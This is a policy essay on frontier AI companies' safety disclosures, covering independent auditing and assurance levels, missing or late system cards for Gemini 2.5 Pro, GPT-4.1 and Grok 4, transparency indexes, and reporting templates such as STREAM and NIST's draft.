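In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that greater transparency alone is not enough. Public documents rarely provide enough detail to show under what conditions a company ran a test, whether the result applies more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of the missing detail should stay secret, so even a developer that wanted to be completely open could not publish everything readers would need to check its conclusions. Someone independent therefore has to see the confidential material and tell the public which of the developer's conclusions it supports.

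*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain in their published reports why their results, which often looked strong, showed that a model was safe. It adds that the companies made too little effort to draw out their models' full abilities, and shared too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered. A shared template could include a section for those explanations, but the company would still write them.

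### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing," in which outside experts with secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, its protections against model theft, and the way it makes safety decisions.

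Not every audit deserves the same trust, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. It also covers risks across the company. The paper wants the leading developers to reach this level soon.
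- **AAL-3** would take still less on trust, but auditors lack the technical and organizational means to reach it.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any materially significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

In the biological example, an AAL-1 auditor might repeat the developer's test and confirm the score, while trusting that the company had supplied the model it planned to release. At AAL-2, the auditor might read internal records, interview staff and discover an earlier run with a more worrying result. A company determined to deceive an AAL-2 auditor might still succeed.

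Including the assurance level in a system card would tell readers how much weight to give an assessor's conclusion. A card that reports only that an "independent assessor" examined the model could describe anything from a few days of chatting with it to months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change, such as after a model update.

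Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organizations could gain work and influence if auditors had a larger role, much as assessment firms could gain if the White House accord defined independence more strictly.

### Evaluators inside the company

By September 2026, the leaders of several frontier developers were calling for outside organizations to work inside their companies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described third-party accountability as something the leading labs might agree on. The difficulty was in the terms of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often had limited model access, information and time. The European code calls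 for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

In its open letter of September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum tried to settle the terms of outside evaluation before companies hired evaluators. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, whose work on face recognition exposed the kind of fault that model cards were meant to reveal. The letter calls for financial independence and openness, and also sets out conditions that would make it harder for a company to control what evaluators find.

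Companies should give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including one-on-one conversations with staff. Staff may mention a test the company abandoned, which an evaluator can't learn about from the finished model alone.

The company should also bring in several organizations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. A system card usually presents a single conclusion, but readers can learn a lot from knowing that competent people who saw the same evidence disagreed.

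Evaluators should be able to speak to the board without management filtering what they say, and to publish their findings and evidence. The company could request redactions only within a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The letter calls for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can count on even if the company dislikes their conclusions.

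The Frontier Model Forum (2025) leaves more to companies. It says that third-party assessments may help to confirm safety claims and add independence, but recommends them only "where appropriate". If companies decide when outside checking is appropriate, they can avoid it when they expect a bad result.

### What companies did with outside findings

Outside evaluations help safety only if somebody acts on them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looked for public evidence that companies had acted on them. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and then narrowed the list.

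The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own public frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

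The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments did little more. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure shows that the public usually can't tell whether a company responded to a warning, not that companies ignored that share of warnings. A developer might have fixed a fault quietly, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it, and the study would count neither. This uncertainty supports the case for follow-up by an outside body. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for response, repair and verification like those in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance.

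This also weakens the case that independent evaluation is enough, because outsiders had already written the reports and most of them produced no visible result. A disclosure floor could address part of the problem by requiring every system card to list significant outside findings about the company's models and state what the company did about each, even if it did nothing.

### Cost, secrecy and too few auditors

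Opponents of mandatory outside checking can point out that it would be slow and expensive. A thorough auditor needs technical staff, secure access and many hours of employees' time, and developers release models often. Illinois limits the burden by requiring audits only once a year and only of large developers, which can presumably afford them. This compromise means auditors will check whether a company complied with the law's framework requirements, but will not necessarily check each system card before a release.

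Companies also worry about confidentiality, since any outsider with deep access could leak a trade secret or a dangerous finding. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. An AI developer could restrict the most sensitive documents to a few auditors who read them on its premises under a nondisclosure agreement. This answers much of the objection, although the same agreement could stop the auditor from telling the public about an unflattering result. Illinois requires the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

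The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give what the State Assembly's analysis called a "nascent industry" time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement. Illinois set a 2028 start date for its audits, while the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. If demand grows faster than the number of competent firms, companies may hire people who can complete a checklist but can't draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

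People also disagree about which evaluators to trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) raised doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test properly without knowing whether the test predicts harm.

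Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Governments would approve the new body's standards. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license the organizations that audit large frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has passed a law requiring officials to study a similar scheme. These proposals could make auditors more trustworthy, but they would take time to set up and would require legislation, which some supporters of private auditing hoped to avoid.

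### What each side would accept from a voluntary floor

A minimum that companies write themselves could gain some legal force without a new statute, so people who want a legal minimum can still use it. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it approaches "industry-consensus best practices". If the Frontier Model Forum or the planned Standards Authority agreed on minimum contents for system cards, each large developer could adopt them in its published framework, and California could fine a company that adopted the list and then ignored it. Supporters of legislation would object if companies used the list as a reason to delay a federal law or override the state ones. They would also want the disclosure duties to cover developers below the revenue threshold, which a voluntary agreement could do only if those developers joined.

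Supporters of outside checking would care more about whether the list helped somebody test a company's claims. Auditors need specific claims to verify, and "we assessed the model and found the risk acceptable" gives them very little to check. The minimum would be more useful to them if it required each developer to state which version of the model it tested, how much elicitation it attempted, which outsiders took part, what access they had and whether they were free to publish. The September letter describes embedded evaluators as a complement to public transparency, so its signatories have no reason to oppose such a list. They would object to a minimum that a company could meet by naming its auditor while keeping the findings private.

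## Whether companies keep disclosure promises that nobody enforces

AI companies have been making unenforced disclosure promises to governments since 2023, and their record on those promises is the best available guide to whether they would keep to a minimum they wrote for themselves. The leading developers usually publish a system card with a major model. But in the spring and summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a prominent model without one.

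| Model | Public release | System card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 (six pages) | The first version was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | Dated August 20, 2025 (seven pages) | None |

### Google's late card

Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free from March 25 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The company published nothing about safety testing. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that this omission broke promises Google had made at the White House and in Seoul. Google's head of product for Gemini had already told TechCrunch that Google considered the model an "experimental" release, according to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against rapid AI development.

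Google published the card on April 16 with a "preview" version that was essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing at first, but twelve days later Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. It published a longer report in late June.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". The model had then been on the market for five months. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its testers had included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It told TIME that it had given the institute access only after the public release, and it named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

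It is harder to say which promise Google broke. PauseAI's strongest charge concerns the eighth Seoul commitment, which is to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in risk assessments. Fortune had asked Google in April whether the UK institute had tested the model, and Google did not answer, so it left the government's part unexplained.

The charge about lateness is weaker. The first Seoul commitment requires a company to assess a model before deploying it, and Google said it had done so internally. PauseAI itself claims only that Google violated the spirit of this commitment. Neither the Seoul text nor the White House text sets a date for publishing a report, so a company could publish one months after releasing the model and still argue that it had kept its promise. The parliamentarians tried to set clearer terms by asking Google to define deployment as the moment the public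 can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they had done their work.

Google's use of the label "experimental" also shows how a company can put off a duty by relabeling a product. People could use the experimental version just as they could the preview, and any risk from misuse was much the same.

### OpenAI's missing card

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for software developers on April 14, two days before Google's card came out. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get its own system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI later pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

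OpenAI was relying on the ambiguous scope of the White House commitments. If "current industry frontier" means the frontier at the time of each release, OpenAI owed no report on GPT-4.1, which was weaker than o3. If it means the frontier of July 2023, OpenAI probably did owe one. GPT-4.1 would probably have counted as a frontier model under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, but the Forum doesn't require members such as OpenAI to publish system cards.

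OpenAI did release some safety results when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which was worse than o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. It scored a strong 0.96 on human-written jailbreak prompts. So a model that isn't at the frontier can still have weaker defenses than the company's more capable models, which is a reason to want a report on it.

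OpenAI also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and said it would publish internal test results more often, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. This was a gain in openness, but OpenAI still held that it could decide for itself which models needed a card.

### xAI's silence

xAI launched Grok 4 late on July 9, 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025) reported. The company had never joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones. Eight days later there was still no card, and xAI did not respond when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether one existed. Earlier versions of Grok had also come out without published safety tests.

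Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Marks worked for a competitor that publishes long system cards, but no outsider could answer his question about which tests xAI had run.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on August 20, contained a finding that the public might have wanted on launch day. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of practical questions that the Forum's fund had helped to pay for, the consumer version of Grok 4 answered 71% correctly. Human experts scored 22.1%. xAI had added filters against help with biological weapons and judged the overall risk of misuse to be low. People may have been using the model for as long as six weeks before they could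 read any of this.

Nolan noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism, though Meta was not late in the same way.

### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check, because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. Twenty companies had signed, but only twelve had published a framework by late 2025.

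At least one signatory had still not kept its promise by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework from Z.ai, the Chinese company that had signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai. Z.ai had missed the deadline by more than a year, regardless of how a word like "frontier" is interpreted. The index also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

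The companies with frameworks have kept the easier part of their commitments. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. A company that announces and explains such a change can still meet the Seoul requirements on transparency. Readers benefit from knowing what the company no longer promises, but a disclosure commitment can't make it keep the original safeguard.

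### Scores for openness

Two long-running indexes cover many more companies, although neither directly measures whether they keep their promises. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores general openness using 100 indicators. Each indicator records whether a company adequately discloses a specific piece of information about the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, or how people use it after release.

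| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Part of the sharp rise and later collapse in these averages comes from changes in method. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked for reports from the companies, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For 2025 the researchers rewrote many indicators and made several of them stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

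The 2025 edition also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average would have fallen from 58 to about 49, roughly half the actual drop.

Some of the decline is real. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of these in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Google's by 6. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025.

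The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Anthropic and Mistral both prepared reports in 2024 but left the researchers to gather the information in 2025. Much of the earlier improvement had depended on researchers asking questions and companies choosing to answer them.

None of this proves that the companies broke their promises, since they had not promised governments most of what the index covers, such as the sources of their training data or their energy use. They did promise to report safety tests, and Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, though often with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. Writer and AI21 Labs finished near the top without signing the Seoul commitments, while xAI, which had signed, tied for last.

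The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If they are right, a public ranking already works as a weak floor. It might work better if companies knew in advance exactly which disclosures would keep them off the bottom, and a disclosure floor would give them roughly that information. But Stanford HAI, which helps run the index, concluded that scores mainly reflect how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than industry-wide incentives. The gap between IBM's 95 and xAI's 14 supports that view.

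### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades safety practice more broadly. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators and weights of their own choosing.

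Only one of the 37 indicators is about the Seoul commitments. It falls under "information sharing", the area closest to disclosure, alongside indicators on incident reporting, publishing system prompts and the company's stance on regulation.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | B- |
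| Meta | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D |
| xAI | Yes | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | F | D- |

The experts graded the top three companies higher for sharing information than for anything else, including their safety practices. Among the lower-ranked companies, signing the Seoul commitments made little visible difference. Z.ai and xAI had signed and Alibaba had not, yet all three received a D for information sharing. Mistral, which had also signed, did no better than DeepSeek, which had not.

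These grades depend heavily on the experts' judgment, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. A different panel might have graded some companies higher or lower, but the gap between the top three and the rest is large enough that it would probably remain.

### What came with the models of 2026

By the second half of 2026, every company that had drawn criticism the year before was publishing some kind of card for at least some of its models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns system cards into trading cards, covers 28 models released up to September 2026. They include Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.6. The website also covers two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

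The collection shows that publishing system cards has spread, including to companies that signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. But it is a selection and dates the models only by month, so it can't be used to judge how reliably companies publish the cards.

xAI has changed the most. It published a card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026 that followed its own safety framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on July 8, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under the company's new trading name, bears the date July 14. For Grok 4.6, the launch and the card both have the date August 12. The gap had shrunk from as much as six weeks to nothing in just over a year.

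SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on time, but five days after the launch it corrected the results of four tests, including one on hacking and one on self-harm, according to the card's changelog. Requiring a complete card on release day may produce more errors of this kind. An early card with a public list of corrections still seems better for readers than a late one, because they can see what changed.

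It is less clear whether SpaceXAI published a card for its next release. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the launch post of September 21, has two paragraphs on safety and cybersecurity, which report that the model let through only 3.3% of risky prompts on the company's own hacking benchmark and came top in an outside biosafety test. The post does not link to a card, though the company may have published one separately. A customer who read only the post would have seen good results and no bad ones. Its successor, Grok 4.8, was still in beta testing at the end of November, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

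Length is the easiest thing to compare in system cards, but it can mislead. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages, whereas Free Systems counts 28,000 words in the one for GPT-6 Astra. Excluding references, xAI's cards grew from seven pages for Grok 4 to 26 for Grok 4.5. Nearly all of the Grok 4 card was about safety, but the sections on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in the Grok 4.5 card don't begin until page 19. Most of the earlier pages show how well the model does at coding, engineering and office work, so the part about safety grew by only a page or two.

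### Why the law makes the record hard to read

Defenders of voluntary commitments could say that the norm of publishing system cards holds. Google and xAI released models without cards, but both published them within weeks after drawing criticism, and xAI now publishes on or close to launch day. Critics could reply that the norm fails when it matters, because the cards contained little detail and came after people had started using the models, and one company declared its model exempt. They could add that xAI improved only once the law required it to.

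The dates fit the critic's last point. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. xAI dated its Grok 4 card 18 days later and said it covered versions available to customers "including in the EU". Since January 2026, California has required a report by the day a model is released, so xAI published all of its 2026 cards under a legal duty. The Grok 4.5 card may have been late under California's law, unless xAI had already met the requirement with a shorter document published elsewhere.

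European law requires developers to publish a summary of a model's training data, the subject companies have been most reluctant to discuss. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) includes an entry for Grok 4.6, which the company updated on the day it put that model on the European market. The Seoul commitments did not call for such a summary.

But the timing does not prove that the law was the cause. Fortune's report and Marks's criticism came only a month before the Grok 4 card, so xAI may have been responding to embarrassment. Axios described Grok 4.5 as the company's first release since going public, and a listed company that sells coding tools to businesses has customers and investors who expect documentation and could have prompted the same card.

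The cases from April 2025 are easier to interpret, because no law yet required a card. Google published a card a week after Fortune's report, which suggests that bad publicity can prompt disclosure without a regulator. OpenAI faced similar criticism that month but did not write a card for GPT-4.1. Google's case isn't free of legal influence, since the European Union had already passed its AI Act and was drafting the code of practice. A company preparing to report to European regulators in August would have needed less extra work to publish something in April.

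Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the European code scored slightly higher for openness than those that had not. The difference came mostly from information about what happens after release, such as usage policies, rather than from safety tests. It may also reflect which companies chose to sign, because a developer that already discloses a lot gives up less by joining. The Chinese companies are also hard to use as a comparison group, because the Future of Life Institute attributes their safety ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative.

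Legal requirements do little to explain why the longest system cards are so long. A company could satisfy California's law with a few pages. Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more than that, and did so before any statute applied to them. Their voluntary practice therefore seems fairly robust, at least for models they consider important. The evidence that a promise alone produces timely disclosure is much weaker for lower-ranked companies, which are also the ones whose practices a minimum standard would need to change.

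A better test would come if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their reporting requirements. Companies could then stop reporting in the United States without risking a fine, although those selling in Europe would still have to give documents to regulators there. If xAI, Meta and Mistral kept publishing full cards on launch day, the case for relying on a voluntary norm would be much stronger.

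## Whether a template can require candor

A company can publish a long system card on launch day and still leave readers unable to compare its model with a competitor's. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards for the Free Systems trading cards. The documents total about 476,000 words, or roughly 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The average document has about 21,600 words, and the average system card has about 30,700.

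Apart from the problem of length, the cards differed in what they covered. Some consisted mostly of capability benchmarks, while others gave more space to safety tests, the model's behavior or the decision to release it. Some reported dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. Even when two developers used the same benchmark, they might have run different subsets of the questions, given their models different tools or set different levels of reasoning effort. Campsie and colleagues concluded that two releases could both include extensive tables of results but provide little evidence for a direct comparison. They didn't attribute this to bad faith, since developers often write new tests when the old ones no longer capture the abilities or risks they care about.

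A shared template could get every developer to report the same test in the same way, but it is less clear whether it could get a company to report something it would rather keep quiet. STREAM, the most detailed template so far for reporting safety tests, was an attempt to do both.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) designed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, in which a model works through a set list of questions or tasks. The eight researchers came mostly from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, an AI governance research organization. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for reports on weapons-related tests, and revised their drafts after 23 experts from government, civil society, universities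 and frontier AI companies commented on them.

The first version has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and harm in question; what score would rule the danger in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how reliably |
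| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested; which safeguards were active; how testers drew out the model's abilities |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no human comparison and what to use instead |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; what would have overturned it; expected improvement soon after release; time staff had to consider the results; disagreements |

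No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. For example, some apply only if people graded the answers, and others only if a model did.

A report earns 0.5 points on a criterion if it meets only the minimum requirement, 1 point if it also includes all or most of the further details, and 0 otherwise. For example, a report that gives a measure of uncertainty such as a 95% confidence interval earns 0.5, and it earns the full point if it also gives the number of times the testers ran the test. The number of runs alone earns nothing. Graders score each test in the card separately, except on the interpretation criteria, which they can apply once to the whole card. McCaslin and colleagues set no passing total, but they think a report that falls short of full marks on any applicable criterion gives outsiders too little information to scrutinize the tests.

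Information counts only if it is in the card itself, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. Developers may leave out dangerous details without losing points if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, receives those details and vouches for them in the card. This exception is much stricter than those in the Seoul commitments, which let the company alone judge what is too risky to publish.

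The interpretation criteria come closest to requiring candor. A developer has to describe the results that would have changed its conclusion and say whether it registered them in advance. It also has to state how long its staff had to consider the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements about them. If there were none, it has to say so. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a model answer for an imaginary company in which three of eight safety staff dissent and the card gives each one's reasons. A real company would be unlikely to disclose this voluntarily.

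### How three cards compared with the standard

Three of the same researchers, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), then graded the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* These were among the most detailed cards of spring 2025, and the companies had written them before STREAM existed. Two researchers graded most of the tests independently, all three settled the differences, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object.

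Of the 23 criteria that applied, 16 were at least partly met by at least one card, and eight of those were fully met. But each developer met a smaller share of the criteria for any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test in the o3 card and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

All three companies reported a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google gave labeled confidence intervals but left out human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no labeled confidence intervals. Google's omission changed how its results looked. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the new model did somewhat better on each of six tests. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly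 within the margin of error on the other three. Google could have included those scores by copying a few figures from the benchmarks' original papers.

None of the cards met the other seven criteria. No developer printed a sample question from any of the tests, described its elicitation in full, or specified what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion about risk. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without a sample, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how the results could combine to indicate a higher level of risk.

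Reed and colleagues suggested that developers might have worried about helping attackers, giving away commercially valuable methods, or letting test questions leak into training data. They thought companies could address much of this by redacting sensitive words, publishing only one question per test, and having an outside body confirm that the elicitation was sound. OpenAI had already published a redacted question in an earlier study. The missing details are also the ones an outsider would most need to dispute a reassuring conclusion, but we can't tell from three cards whether that influenced the companies.

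Nobody appears to have published a similar grading of the much longer cards of 2026. STREAM also doesn't seem to have a version for other risks, although McCaslin and colleagues thought extending it to cyberattacks or AI self-improvement would be fairly easy. Trials in which people attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model would be harder to cover, and McCaslin and colleagues offered only preliminary guidance on them. These trials are becoming more important as models approach the top scores on question-and-answer tests.

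### The other candidates

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, released a broader set of templates in July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers datasets and models of every kind. NIST intends to pass the draft to a private-sector standards committee, which could propose it as an international standard. Using it would be voluntary.

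The basic template for models has eight main fields. Only the first, which identifies the model, is required. Governance information is recommended, and everything else, including evaluation, is optional. A developer could therefore conform to the template without reporting any test results.

NIST's more detailed default version recommends publishing test results but leaves outside evaluations and confidence intervals optional. It recommends an analysis of risks if someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to this model or a similar one. That condition is a poor fit for dangerous capabilities, because the developer in the biological weapons example may be the first to discover the problem. The recommendation does not apply until someone reports such harm publicly, so it will never apply if every developer waits for another to report first.

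The draft also excludes whole systems, including the filters that block harmful answers. Developers often rely on these filters when they argue that a capable model is safe to release. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on systems in its comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST took comments on the July draft until September 16 and said its next revision might be the last.

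The most promising part of the draft is a mechanism called a profile. Anyone can write a profile that adds fields to the template or makes optional ones compulsory, but a profile can't weaken the template. The Frontier Model Forum or the planned Standards Authority could write a frontier-model profile that requires test results and adopts STREAM's criteria for reporting them. The companies would then have most of a minimum disclosure standard without designing a format from scratch.

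Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) is more demanding about results. For a frontier model that customers reach through the developer's own servers, it calls on the developer to publish details of the methods, results, limitations and gaps of any evaluation before release, whether by the company or an outsider. This would include evaluations that went badly. The guidance allows exceptions where publication would be harmful enough. It also recommends a "pre-systems card", which sets out the planned tests before development begins.

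Partnership on AI's separate checklist for unreleased frontier models omits both the pre-systems card and the public report on evaluations. Such models can pose risks too. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) offers a table of items for reporting on internal use. A developer could include these items in its next system card, which would be convenient but might miss uses unconnected to the new model, such as general AI research. It could also publish a separate report at regular intervals.

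Nobody enforces most of these templates. The European Union's documentation form has legal force, but companies fill it in for regulators and business customers, not the public. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, act as the enforcer. A researcher who claimed that a model refused 99% of jailbreak attempts, for example, would have to provide the jailbreaks, the grading rules and the model version. Developers usually keep the jailbreaks private and leave out the grading rules. Conference organizers can penalize researchers by rejecting their papers, but a company doesn't need their approval to publish a system card.

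Companies would also have to decide how much detail readers can use. If a developer reported 30 tests with everything STREAM requires, the card would be even longer. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes concise summaries of evaluations, partly to make them more accessible. A sensible compromise would be to put a table with one row per test at the front of the card and the full details in an appendix.

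### One result, filled in

The o3 card's result on the Virology Capabilities Test is a good example to try in such a row because Reed and colleagues examined it closely. Their comparison provides some of the entries, and OpenAI would have to supply or confirm the rest.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Virology Capabilities Test, early version; choose one answer per question |
| Model version | o3; OpenAI to confirm the exact version and which safeguards were active |
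| Elicitation | OpenAI to give prompts, tools and hours of effort (none of the three cards described elicitation in full) |
| Number of trials | OpenAI to give the number of questions and of complete runs |
| Result | 59% correct |
| Comparison model | o1, OpenAI's earlier model: 59% correct |
| Uncertainty | No labeled confidence interval in the card |
| Effect on release decision | OpenAI to explain how much this score counted and what score would have changed its conclusion |

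Without an uncertainty estimate, even a simple comparison of the two scores can mislead. If OpenAI ran about as many questions as the 322 in the finished test, once each, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly five points on either side of 59%. One model could have been several points better than the other even though their scores were the same.

The test's format mattered more. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which a model must pick every correct answer to each question. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A nine-point gap on 322 questions is larger than chance would usually produce. So a reader of the original row would conclude that o3 was no better than its predecessor at solving virology lab problems, when it had improved noticeably.

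OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out, so OpenAI wasn't hiding anything here. It could have filled in every cell of a template honestly and still given readers the wrong impression.

The format also affects the comparison with people. The human experts scored 22.1% on the harder version, so comparing that with o3's 59% on the easier one would suggest that the model led by 37 points. On the same version, it led by about 22. A template could prevent this mistake by requiring developers to state whether the people and the model took the same test. It could also require a correction when a test's creators change their recommended method, though developers would then have to keep updating cards for old models.

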